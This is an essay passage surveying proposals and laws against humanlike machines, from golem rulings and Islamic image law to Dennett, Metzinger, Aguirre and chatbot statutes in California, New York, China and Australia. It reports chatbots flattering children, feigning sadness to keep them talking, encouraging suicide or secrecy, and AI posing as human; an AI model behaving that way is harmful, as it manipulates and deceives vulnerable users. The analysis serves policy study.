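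Local journalists have had less freedom. When the ban reached Uruzgan, the state television branch there became a radio station, and officials told reporters for national and foreign media not to take photographs or film interviews. On 27 November 2026, police in the province arrested five journalists and held them for more than ten hours. The Pakistani outlet Express News took these details from Reporters Without Borders in *افغان طالبان رجیم میں آزادی صحافت سلب* (2026), and still gave the number of provinces with a ban as 25. The stated offence was filming an event without permission, so the arrests are not clear evidence of how officials enforce Article 17.

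Kabul still had television in the autumn of 2026. On 6 September, security forces raided the Kabul station Rah-e-Farda TV, forced it off the air and took away its owner. CPJ's *Taliban shut down Rah-e-Farda TV after coverage of crackdown on Shiite minority* (2026) links the raid to the station's news coverage, not to its pictures of living beings.

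## Calls to forbid humanlike machines, from the golem to 2025

In a Babylonian Talmud passage translated in Posen Library's *The Righteous Create Beings* (2025), the fourth-century rabbi Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira. When the man doesn't reply to him, Zeira concludes that a colleague made the man and says, "Return to your dust!" In the next lines, two other rabbis study the *Book of Creation*, a mystical work, every Sabbath eve and make a calf, which they eat.

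Jews later called an artificial man of this kind a golem. Nobody in the passage criticises Rava for making a man who could walk, though Maimonides later forbade Jews to make even a statue of a complete human figure. The rabbis who later discussed the story asked what the man was, but said little about whether Rava should have made him.

### Whether a golem counts

Zvi Ashkenazi, a rabbi who died in 1718, had an ancestor, Elijah of Chelm, who was said to have made a golem. In *Chakham Tzvi 93*, Ashkenazi asks whether a golem could be one of the ten men needed for certain Jewish prayers. The Bible says that God will be sanctified "within the children of Israel", which seems to exclude a man with no parents. But the Talmud treats someone who raises an orphan as the child's parent, so perhaps what a righteous man makes is also his child.

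Ashkenazi ruled that a golem could not count toward a prayer group because Zeira had destroyed the man Rava made. He argued that this was not murder, since he read Genesis 9:6 as protecting only a human being who formed inside another. But destroying something useful would still have been wrong, and the man would have been useful if he could complete a prayer group. This argument assumes that Zeira considered this use before destroying him, and nothing in the story suggests that he did.

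Ashkenazi's son, Jacob Emden, thought the golem was an animal in human shape. But Rava's man had found his way to Zeira, so perhaps he could hear, and Jewish law gives full standing to a person who can hear but not speak. Emden answered that a being able to hear would also have been able to speak, and supposed that the man followed gestures, like a dog trained to fetch and carry. Emden also passed on a family story that Elijah's golem kept growing until Elijah feared it would destroy the world. Elijah pulled the divine name off its forehead, and it scratched his face before it turned to dust. The better-known story of the golem of Prague came later, and Nevins (2019), in *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*, finds no explicit mention of it before 1847.

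Daniel Nevins wrote his study as a ruling for the Conservative movement in American Judaism, whose law committee approved it 18 to 0. He names four areas of Jewish law that bear on AI: agency, damage by animals and property, whose life to save first, and the golem. He does not include the ban on images. He concludes that a robot may bring a prayer book to a person who cannot get up, but cannot fulfil a commandment itself, because it is not a person.

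He admits that defining a person is risky, since some people will lack whatever ability the definition requires. He answers that those people still belong to a class that has the ability, while machines "currently" have no sense of self or obligation. The word "currently" leaves room for a future machine to qualify, but elsewhere he writes that engineers can manufacture intelligence and not a soul, which would rule it out permanently. He does want to ban weapons that kill people without human direction, whatever they look like.

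The Israeli rabbi Michael Abraham also treated the question as one of status when a reader asked about robots designed to look like men or women. He replied in *Robots, the Near Future, and Jewish Law* that such a robot is legally a machine. Gil Student, who wrote about Barbie dolls, complains in *AI, Golem and Not-So-Silly Questions* (The Jewish Link, 2025) that Jewish discussion of AI often begins and ends with the golem.

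### Robots under the law on pictures

Muslim jurists have been more willing to treat a humanoid robot as an image. In *Is It Permissible to Produce Robots That Don’t Resemble Human Beings?*, Weltch reports a fatwa from Dar al-Mustafa, a religious school in Tarim, the Yemeni town whose mufti had allowed photographs. Under the fatwa, making a robot with all its limbs is a major sin, even if the robot has no human face or skin and will only clean floors. Children's toys are exempt because of Aisha's dolls.

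The fatwa also applies the old test of whether a living creature could survive without the part the robot lacks. Only outward form matters, so the lack of a liver does not make a robot lawful. Shafi'i scholars disagree on whether to allow a robot that lacks the lower half of its body, so a torso on a wheeled base might be lawful even though the same torso on legs is forbidden.

People may still keep a forbidden robot for housework or farming. Al-Nawawi similarly let a family walk on a carpet even though its weaver had sinned by making it. Oddly, this means a pious hotel owner could use a robot that no pious engineer could build. Weltch also mentions scholars who would forbid only figures that people worship, and they would presumably allow both building and using such robots.

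Ismail Moosa, a mufti whose answer to a robotics student appears on IslamQA, bases his ruling on the face instead. He forbids robots in the shape of people, animals or insects unless they have no visible eyes, nose and mouth. The student may research robotics or work for a robot company as long as he does not sculpt the faces. Moosa would therefore allow a cleaning robot with two arms, two legs and a blank head, although the Tarim fatwa condemns whoever made it.

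Shia authorities disagree about whether it is permissible to make a complete three-dimensional human figure. According to Ijtihadnet, Ali al-Sistani, the leading cleric in Iraq, forbids it, while Ali Khamenei of Iran allowed it. Neither ruling is specifically about robots.

All these tests concern a robot's shape. The Saudi scholar Muhammad ibn Uthaymin came closer to counting behaviour as part of a likeness. In IslamQA's *Playing with toys in the shape of people or animals* (2002), he is uneasy about a complete, lifelike doll, "especially if it can move or speak", because it fully imitates God's creation, but he does not call it definitely forbidden.

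The strict rulings could make life harder for disabled and elderly people, since a robot built to lift someone out of bed may need arms and a stable body. In the essay *A comparative reflection between Islamic jurisprudence and advanced technology*, Beddouda, an educator and not a jurist, takes the hadith about breathing life into pictures as a reminder that people can imitate life but cannot give it. Beddouda still accepts humanoid robots that help the elderly or assist in rehabilitation.

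### Software without a body

Few authorities in either religion have applied image law to software. In IslamWeb's *Using artificial intelligence*, a questioner pointed out that neural networks try to simulate the human brain. The answer permits AI and robots for any lawful benefit but does not mention images. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of jurists from many countries, adopted *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. According to Calm Faith, a website that summarises the resolution, it permits people to develop and use AI by default.

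In *Artificial Intelligence, Talmud, and Sharia*, Yonatan Zunger, an engineer and not a religious scholar, suspects that the hadith on images would forbid research on a humanlike mind, since people might revere something that seemed alive. He thinks Jewish law would allow the research and encourage people to treat a possibly living machine well. The fatwas above are less strict than he expected, perhaps because the jurists' tests concern heads and limbs, which a program lacks.

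Jurists disagree about whether image law forbids pictures made by AI. IslamWeb's *Electronic Photography Through Artificial Intelligence* (2023) permits realistic AI pictures of people. Ata Abu Al-Rashtah forbids them in *Using Artificial Intelligence in the Field of Photography, Drawing, and Videos* (December 2025). He leads Hizb ut-Tahrir, an Islamist party that several countries have banned. He allows photographs for much the same reason as al-Muti'i, but argues that an AI program produces a new likeness. He also objects that AI can be used to deceive, for example by showing a preacher giving a sermon he never gave.

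Some religious rulings on AI have nothing to do with likeness. Aaj News' *Egypt’s Fatwa Authority rules AI-based Quran interpretation impermissible* (January 2026) reported that Dar al-Ifta had forbidden people to rely on AI to interpret the Quran because it might mislead them.

### The Vatican on passing AI off as a person

The Catholic Church has come nearer to a rule about humanlike software. In January 2025, two Vatican departments issued *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence. It says that people should always avoid misrepresenting AI as a person, and that doing so for fraud is a grave wrong that could erode trust in society. The note also condemns using AI to deceive people in education and in personal relationships. It holds that a machine can imitate empathy but cannot feel it, so a person who receives the imitation misses something that only another person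 can give.

The note also cites the commandment against images and warns that AI may be more seductive than the idols of the Psalms, which have mouths but cannot speak. But it does not forbid building such systems. It objects to misrepresentation and to putting a made thing in God's place, and both depend on what people do with a machine.

Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI.

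### Proposals about presentation

Secular writers reached similar conclusions about deception earlier. In 2010 two British research councils brought together experts who wrote five principles for robotics. Under the fourth, designers should not make robots deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users, and a robot's "machine nature should be transparent". The experts worried that someone who had grown attached to a robot pet might pay for whatever its maker said it needed.

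The same experts thought robot toys could comfort people who could not keep a real pet. They therefore let a robot give an impression of intelligence, provided its users could find out what it was. This would allow a machine with a face and a pleasant voice.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett wanted something much harsher. In *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (*The Atlantic*, May 2023), he called for laws that would severely punish both making counterfeit people and passing them along. He argued that democracy depends on properly informed citizens, and that machines posing as people could exploit citizens' fears and distract them until they could no longer govern themselves. People are easy to fool this way because they naturally treat anything that talks sensibly as having a mind.

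Dennett had some evidence from his own case. For *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser trained a version of GPT-3, an early language model, on Dennett's writings, with his permission. Experts on his work then tried to pick his real answer to a question from a set of five, where the model had written the other four. They succeeded about half the time, which is better than chance but not good enough to reliably protect people from an impostor.

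Humanlike presentation often helps people, which is the main difficulty with a broad ban. In 2023 a team led by Sean Metzger and Edward Chang reported in *Nature* that a brain implant had let a paralysed woman speak through a face on a screen. They modelled the synthetic voice on a recording of her from before her stroke. A ban on all human-sounding machines would forbid this, although a rule against posing as someone else would not.

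Companion chatbots are harder to assess. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) that talking to one relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person. The finding does not show the effects over several years, or whether users see their friends less. Telling people they are talking to AI may also reduce the benefit. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak (2024) found that AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but that people felt less heard when they learned a reply came from AI. Supporters of disclosure could answer that they object to comfort based on a mistake.

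Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, worried about a different mistake. In an August 2025 essay on what he called "seemingly conscious AI", he argued that companies could soon build a system that combines fluent speech, a long memory, an empathetic personality and claims to have feelings. He saw no evidence that such a system would be conscious, but he expected many users to think it was and to campaign for its rights. He thought this would divide society and distract people from the welfare of humans and animals, so he wanted companies to agree not to build AI that claims to have feelings or to suffer.

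Larissa Schiavo of Eleos AI, a group that studies the welfare of AI systems, told TechCrunch that people could worry about both users' delusions and AI welfare. If Suleyman is wrong about consciousness, a company that followed his proposal by training its systems never to say they were suffering would remove one possible sign that they were. That sign is not very reliable, since a system can also learn from human writing to say it is suffering.

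### Proposals about consciousness

In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims at machine consciousness or knowingly risks it. He argued that people should not recklessly add to the world's suffering, and that nobody understands consciousness well enough to know which machines would suffer. Because people can copy software, one mistake could cause enormous suffering.

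Metzinger sets out four conditions a system must meet to suffer. It must be conscious and have a model of itself, and some of its states must feel bad to it. It must also be unable to recognise its self-model as a model, so that it experiences the bad states as its own. Engineers who could reliably prevent any one of these conditions would prevent suffering, but they cannot currently measure all four.

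Some theories do offer engineers a plan for building a conscious machine. Nevins describes the neuroscientist Michael Graziano's view that consciousness is the brain's simplified account of its own attention. Graziano thought that, with enough money and effort, researchers could build a machine with such an account within a decade. Metzinger's ban would clearly cover that project, but it is much less clear whether it covers a company that trains a large chatbot for office work and has no opinion about consciousness. Because the ban includes the word "knowingly," the company might even benefit from not investigating.

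*Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025), by Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas, would instead allow research on conscious systems if it helps people understand and prevent AI suffering, and if researchers take effective steps to limit the risk. Butlin and Lappas argue that ignorance is also dangerous, since someone may build a conscious machine by accident and not recognise it. The weakness of their position is that researchers would often judge their own precautions.

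Jeff Sebo and Eric Schwitzgebel, the philosopher who helped to build the imitation Dennett, argue in *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* (2025) that a machine should prompt feelings in its users that fit its real moral status. A chatbot with no inner life that begs its user not to log off breaks this rule. So does a conscious system in a dull metal box that nobody minds switching off. Suleyman's policy of making a machine seem not to be conscious would also break the rule if the machine were conscious.

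Schwitzgebel has also argued, with Mara Garza, that companies should avoid building systems whose moral status is unclear. This is sensibly cautious, but it could rule out many systems, because experts disagree about what gives a being moral status. Schwitzgebel and Sebo list that disagreement among the obstacles to their own policy.

### Proposals about ability

The best-known ban on machines with human abilities is fictional. Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965) takes place thousands of years after a crusade against computers and thinking machines. The crusade left a commandment: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind." Herbert plainly modelled its wording on Exodus. An old woman in the novel explains that people had once handed their thinking over to machines, but doing so only allowed other people with machines to enslave them. She thinks the commandment should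 have forbidden machines that "counterfeit" a human mind.

A ban on likenesses and a ban on counterfeits would cover different machines. A computer that plans a harvest as well as a person could be a likeness of a human mind, but it counterfeits nothing if everyone knows it is a computer. The wider ban, on likenesses, seems to have prevailed in Herbert's world, since specially trained people called mentats do the calculations. Even so, his glossary mentions two planets that escaped the worst of the crusade and still excel at making machines.

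Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, an American group concerned with risks from AI, has proposed a narrower ban for the real world. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he distinguishes between a system's autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would allow systems that are strong in one or two of these. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins may be highly intelligent but is neither general nor autonomous, and a self-driving car is autonomous within one task. He would ban systems that combine all three at a high level, because they could replace people entirely and might escape human control.

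Since those features are hard to measure, Aguirre relies partly on computing power. He suggests limits of 10<sup>27</sup> operations for training a system and 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second for running it. He would also make developers liable for harm in proportion to how far a system combines the three features.

A limit on computing power is easier to check than a definition of intelligence, but it doesn't measure intelligence. Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relation between computing power and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, because better methods produce more capable systems on the same hardware. The limit would therefore have to fall over time to keep out equally capable systems.

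In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more generally that restricting powerful AI to a few approved developers is hard to enforce and concentrates power, and that society should instead become better at withstanding misuse and accidents. Aguirre could reply that his ban would apply to everyone, including the largest companies. But governments would still have to enforce it against one another, and it would delay any medical research or help for disabled people that depended on such systems.

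### Counterfeit money

Dennett meant the word "counterfeit" seriously and pointed out that laws against fake money have worked fairly well. In 2024 the European Central Bank counted 18 counterfeits for every million genuine euro notes in circulation.

These laws work partly because only the state may issue banknotes. It can give every note special paper, watermarks and other features that a shopkeeper can check. A bank that finds a forged note keeps it, and the holder loses the money, which gives people a reason to check their notes carefully. The law also covers several stages of forgery, from having the printing plate to knowingly spending the note.

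United States law limits how closely a printed picture may resemble a banknote. Anyone may print one in colour on one side of the paper if it is less than three-quarters of the real size or more than one and a half times as large. A publisher can measure this before printing. Manufacturers also design many colour copiers to detect a pattern of small circles on banknotes and block copying. Dennett hoped that technology companies would install something similar for counterfeit people.

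Only some of this applies to AI. A few large companies could mark what their systems produce, as copier makers cooperated over banknotes. But developers have also released many capable models that anyone can download and run without a mark, and most marks can be removed from text by rewording it. People also have no equivalent of a banknote's watermark to show that they are genuine. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues suggest in *Personhood Credentials* (2024) that trusted bodies could give people a digital proof that they are human without revealing who they are. This would make the comparison with money closer, but it would shut out people who could not get the proof or did not trust its issuer.

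The precedent also fits some uses of AI much better than others. It suits a caller who pretends to be someone's grandson, because the victim would hang up if she knew, but not a companion chatbot whose user knows it is software and still wants to talk to it.

### Human cloning

The other common precedent is the ban on cloning people. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, gave human cloning as an example of a technology that society had stopped. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and many countries soon banned using the technique to produce a child. The United Nations' 2005 declaration against human cloning is not binding, and the United States never passed a federal ban, but nobody has produced a confirmed human clone.

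British law shows how precise such a ban can be. The Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001 made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman an embryo created by any means other than fertilisation. Researchers with a licence could still clone embryos for study. Because the law banned a single physical act, a doctor would know whether she was about to commit it.

Biology also made enforcement easier. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and a similar attempt with people would need many eggs, many willing women and a clinic, and would probably end in miscarriages and sick children. Few people wanted a clone badly enough to accept this, and no company or country expected to fall behind without one. The law may therefore be only part of the reason people haven't been cloned. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, which made human cloning look more feasible,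 but still no one is known to have done it. That same year, however, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited, despite wide agreement that nobody should do this yet.

Training the largest AI systems, like cloning, requires scarce equipment that governments can track. This gives Aguirre's proposal a better chance than a ban on humanlike chatbots, which people can run on much cheaper machines. But failed AI experiments are cheap and hurt nobody directly, copies of a finished system cost almost nothing, and companies and governments badly want the results. Developers also have no step as definite as implanting an embryo by which to know that they are about to create a conscious machine.

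Religious authorities have disagreed about cloning too. Feqhe Moaser, an encyclopedia of Shia law, describes views ranging from permission to an absolute ban. It lists al-Sistani among the jurists who allow human cloning, though he forbids people to sculpt a complete human figure.

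## How laws define humanlike AI, 2018 to 2026

In 2018, California passed one of the first laws against machines that pose as people, five years before Dennett called for much harsher measures. The law, which took effect in July 2019, bans using a bot online to mislead someone about whether it is a machine in order to deceive them into buying something or to sway a vote. Bot users can comply by clearly disclosing that the account is a bot.

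This rule depends on the bot owner's purpose, which a prosecutor has to show. A bot that poses as a lonely widower just to keep strangers talking does not break it, because its owner isn't selling anything or campaigning.

### From notices to restrictions

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act applies regardless of intent. Since 2 August 2026, it has required companies that provide AI systems meant to deal directly with people to design them so that people learn they are dealing with AI. The requirement does not apply if this would already be obvious to a reasonably observant person, as it presumably would be, at least at first, to someone who downloads an app called "AI Girlfriend".

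New York's first law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. The Business Council, a business lobby in the state, says in its memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that the law covers systems designed to simulate a lasting human relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about the user's personal life. The law requires companies to remind users that they are not talking to a person and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* gives the maximum penalty as $15,000 a day.

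Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 243 on 13 October 2025, and its main duties took effect on 1 January 2026. The law defines a companion chatbot partly by what the system can do. *SB 1119* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill, quotes the definition, which covers a system "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and of sustaining a relationship across several conversations. New York's definition depends on what the designers intended to build, but a general assistant may be capable of acting as a friend even if nobody designed it as one. SB 243 exempts customer service bots, workplace tools, video game characters and stand-alone voice devices.

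SB 243 is still mainly about disclosure. The operator must say that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would take it for a human, so this requirement depends on the chatbot's effect on people. The operator must always tell users it knows are minors, and must remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material for minors. Anyone the operator injures by breaking the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

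A stricter California bill from the same year would have kept minors away from any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversation. Newsom vetoed it but promised another bill. OpenAI and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media then proposed a ballot measure, but dropped it after other child safety groups objected to it and to bypassing the legislature.

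Newsom signed the resulting bill, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported it. The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. His parents are suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's part in his death.

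As amended in June, the bill limited children by default to one hour per conversation and two hours a day, and only a parent could change these limits. It also required measures to stop a chatbot from telling a child that it was sentient, conscious or human, or from flattering the child too much. A chatbot that showed a notice on every screen could still break these rules by what it told the child.

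### China adds a word

China's internet regulator released a draft regulation on "anthropomorphic" AI in the last days of 2025. It covered services that simulate human personality, thinking and communication and that "engage in emotional interaction with humans". Singer and Sheehan (2026) point out in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* that nearly every public chatbot could fit this description, since most will discuss feelings if the user brings them up. The draft did not define "emotional companionship services", but it set extra requirements for them, which suggested that the main category was wider than companions.

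Singer and Sheehan doubted that the regulator wanted such a wide scope. The draft required companies to get each user's separate consent before training a model on that user's conversations, and applying this rule to every chatbot would have badly slowed Chinese developers.

Five agencies published the final measures on 10 April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they cover only services that provide "ongoing" emotional interaction. They expressly exclude services that do not, such as customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research. An office assistant therefore no longer counts as a companion because of one sympathetic answer, but it is less clear how much emotional interaction would count as "ongoing".

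The agencies softened other parts of the draft too. Companies now need separate consent only when they train on sensitive personal information. The draft had required a human employee to take over any conversation in which a user clearly raised self-harm, but the final text requires the company to step in and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

The final measures are stricter about children, however. The draft let minors use companionship services if a guardian agreed. The final measures forbid companies to offer any minor a virtual partner or family member, even with a parent's consent, and require a guardian's consent for children under 14 to use other humanlike services.

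The draft had instead banned imitations of relatives for elderly users, but Latham & Watkins list only guidance, warnings and prompt help among the final duties towards the elderly. An eighty-year-old widow can apparently talk to an imitation of her son, even though the rules bar a fifteen-year-old boy from having an imitation brother. Keeping the ban for the elderly might have prevented some fraud, but it would also have denied comfort to adults who knew they were talking to an imitation.

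The fines are small, with a maximum of 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when someone is harmed. The authorities can also order a company to stop the service, which is a better tool than a fine. A company must file a safety assessment before launching a service, and again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that the company has filed it. These rules make large services easy to find, much as copier makers can block the copying of banknotes without anyone watching each copier.

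### Hong Yanqing's test

While the draft was open for comment, the legal scholar Hong Yanqing proposed a way to decide when a conversation becomes an "emotional interaction". Hong sits on the committee that writes China's technical standards for cybersecurity, which had begun work on a standard to go with the regulation. As Singer and Sheehan describe the proposal, it has three criteria, and a system that meets any two is covered:

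- The system can recognise emotions, and this function is switched on.
- What it recognises affects its replies.
- It replies in a "structured empathetic style".

These criteria overlap. A system must recognise an emotion before it can adjust its replies to it, so any system that meets the second criterion also meets the first and is covered. A system could otherwise meet two criteria only if it recognised emotions and replied empathetically without basing its replies on the emotions it recognised, which would be an odd design. In practice, the test mostly covers systems that recognise the user's feelings and respond to them.

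A chatbot that uses the same warm script with every user would fall outside the definition. This exclusion seems sensible if the worry is manipulation, since a fixed script can't adapt to exploit a user's bad mood. But lonely people can become attached to a scripted chatbot too.

A modern language model has no separate part for recognising emotions. It learned from human writing to reply differently to "my dog died" than to "my dog is brown". If an inspector counts this as emotion recognition, almost every chatbot meets the first two criteria, but hardly any do if the inspector requires a dedicated component. An outsider can judge the style of a reply by reading it, but checking the first two criteria may require access to the system. The word "ongoing" in the final measures narrows the scope but doesn't resolve these problems.

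### New York's twelve features

New York went further on 28 October 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) defines a "covered AI companion" as any generative AI system that people can talk or write to and that "provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". China requires the interaction to be both emotional and ongoing, but New York requires only the responses to be ongoing, which is true of any chatbot that can answer a follow-up question.

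The law lists twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature that operators may not provide to minors. Four concern plainly harmful output: promoting suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or drug abuse; encouraging secrecy or isolation; putting engagement ahead of the system's own safety rules; and sexually explicit material. The other eight are about humanlike behaviour:

- suggesting that the system is a real or fictional character that is human, alive or has human emotions;
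- implying a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority;
- presenting output as the system's own opinions or as emotional appeals;
- flattery or sycophancy;
- raising the user's emotions without being asked;
- using personal or health information from more than twelve hours ago or from any earlier session;
- deceiving minors about the system's "mechanical and non-sentient nature";
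- any other feature that simulates companionship or deceives minors, if the attorney general adds it by regulation.

Most of these are rules by form. They depend on what the chatbot's output says or implies, so showing that the company had good intentions is not a defense. The clause on deceiving minors is closer to a rule by effect, but it covers any output with a "capacity or tendency" to deceive people, including "credulous and unthinking minors", so no one has to prove that a child was actually deceived.

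The list covers some harmless uses, such as a history app that lets a class question Abraham Lincoln. The app presents itself as a human character, even if every pupil knows that Lincoln is dead. The clause on sentience also assumes that no chatbot is conscious, which is reasonable for a consumer law in 2026. If that assumption proved wrong, the law would treat a chatbot as unsafe for truthfully telling a child that it was conscious.

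### Exemptions, age checks and penalties

The law exempts systems that a business uses internally. It also exempts systems that a business offers solely for customer service, or solely for efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance, if they cannot respond on other topics. An airline's booking bot is therefore exempt if it can discuss only flights, but a general assistant that also books flights is not. The law has no separate exemption for schools.

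Operators may provide the listed features to adults, but only after using an approved method to establish that the user is not a "covered minor", which the law defines as someone the operator actually knows to be under 18. Every user therefore gets the child's version until they pass an age check. The knowledge requirement matters mainly when a child passes the check but the company knows the child is under 18.

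Until the attorney general's rules are in force, an operator can accept a user's word that he is a child but not that he is an adult. It must offer more than one way to verify age, at least one of which must either not rely on government identification or keep the user anonymous to the operator. It must delete the information used immediately after the check, unless another law requires keeping it.

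Only the attorney general can enforce the law in court. Penalties run up to $25,000 per violation, and a court can order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The text does not specify whether a thousand flattering replies to one child count as one violation or a thousand. The maximum penalty would be $25,000 in the first case and $25 million in the second, so someone will probably litigate the question.

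### Three drafts

Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced the bill in January 2026, and legislators rewrote it twice. The original, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), barred chatbots from referring to themselves with "I", "my" or "me" when talking to minors. It also let injured people sue. If a chatbot had encouraged a user to do something harmful and the user did it, the court would presume that the chatbot had contributed to the injury unless the company showed otherwise. The second draft, under the same title, dropped both provisions.

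| | January draft | Second draft | Signed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name for covered systems | Advanced chatbot | Advanced chatbot | Covered AI companion |
| Ban on "I", "my" and "me" | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on flattery | Only if it comes before the user's safety | Any flattery | Any flattery |
| Lawsuits by injured people | Yes | No | No |
| Developers named as responsible parties | Yes | Yes | No |
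| Exemption for research or technical help | No | No | Yes, if limited to that purpose |

The signed version of New York's law replaced the term "advanced chatbot" with "AI companion" but kept the wording of the definition, so the new name changed very little. The law is broader than "AI companion" in its title suggests.

Later drafts of the bill were weaker in some ways but stricter in others. The January draft treated personal opinions and most of the other humanlike features as examples of simulating companionship, so a company might have argued that an opinion about a poem didn't simulate companionship. From the second draft on, the bill banned each feature separately, and it banned flattery even if it endangered no one.

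The ban on "I" came closest to a rule based purely on form. A company could have checked for compliance with a simple search, and every sentence would have reminded a child that no person was there. But the ban would have made ordinary conversation clumsy, and a chatbot can manipulate a child without first-person pronouns, for example by saying "Nobody else understands you."

### The case for the law and against it

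The sponsors' main argument is that chatbots have contributed to children's deaths. At the signing, as LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, Hochul read from a letter by a California mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. Hochul promised that minors would no longer have chatbots that "pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends". She also said chatbots could no longer keep sensitive information about a minor's health, but the law restricts using old information, not storing it.

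Those deaths support the ban on encouraging suicide more directly than the ban on flattery. The sponsors had a separate argument for restricting humanlike features, based on attachment. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) describes their memo, which refers to chatbots that simulate sadness when a young user tries to leave, so that the child feels guilty and stays. On this view, companies use humanlike behavior to keep children talking, and a notice that the chatbot is AI will not help a child who already knows.

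When Gonzalez introduced the bill, James Steyer of Common Sense Media said that three in four teenagers use AI companions (New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*). His organisation's 2025 survey counted anyone who had tried one even once as a user. About half of teenagers used them regularly.

The Business Council objected that the bill would cover tutoring tools, language apps and reading aids that pose none of these dangers. Its memo addressed an early draft, and legislators later removed several provisions it opposed, including the pronoun ban and the private lawsuits. Its complaint that a shopping assistant could not say "I found three options for you" was weak even then, because the January draft already exempted chatbots that only give information about products.

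The Council's complaint about education has held up better. It asked what would happen to an AI tutor that told a pupil "I think you did a great job on that answer", and the signed law still forbids personal opinions and flattery, with no exemption for schools. The Council also objected that a company could be liable even if its chatbot disclosed in every conversation that it was AI. The sponsors could accept that liability because they don't think disclosure is enough.

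Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, calls the law deeply flawed. According to Brinsa, the group warns that companies may restrict homework help and coding assistants for minors, and it is concerned that the law's vague wording conflicts with the constitutional protection of free speech.

Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a research group, told the Associated Press that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). The group also noted that the ban applies to features that produce the listed output "at any point" in an interaction, so a single stray sentence might violate it. Because language models produce varied output, no developer can promise that one will never flatter a user.

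In the group's best example, a child tells a chatbot about a peanut allergy, then asks the next day about a chocolate bar with peanuts in it. The allergy is health information from an earlier session, so the law seems to bar the chatbot from using it to warn the child. The sponsors wanted to stop companies from using a child's confidences to build intimacy, but the clause has no exception for safety. The attorney general can write regulations to carry out the law, though a regulation probably could not permit what the statute forbids.

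### Australia's clause on intimacy

On the day Hochul signed the New York law, Australia's House of Representatives passed a bill imposing a "digital duty of care" on online services. The government had accepted an amendment from Kate Chaney, an independent member, which adds to the bill's list of harms any chatbot behaviour that "simulates emotional intimacy and encourages or fosters" dependence in a child, so that the chatbot takes the place of other people. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026) quotes the amendment's wording from the Guardian.

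Because of the "and," a chatbot meets the definition only if it both expresses intimacy and fosters dependence. Calling a child "dear" is not enough, nor is having a child rely on it for spelling. The clause combines a rule by form with a rule by effect, and it would exempt most of the harmless cases that concern New York's critics. But dependence takes time to appear, and a regulator would have to show that the chatbot encouraged it. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* notes that the amendment does not stop children from using chatbots.

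The opposition was against the bill and the government had no majority in the Senate, so the government made a deal with the Greens. The deal raised the maximum penalty from 109 million Australian dollars to 5 percent of a company's global revenue, and the Senate passed the bill on 25 November by 36 votes to 23. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026) confirms that the law covers AI chatbots. Neither that report nor So's *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (2026) mentions Chaney's clause, so the clause's final wording may differ.

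The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal the law if he wins the 2028 election.

### "I'm proud of you for telling me that"

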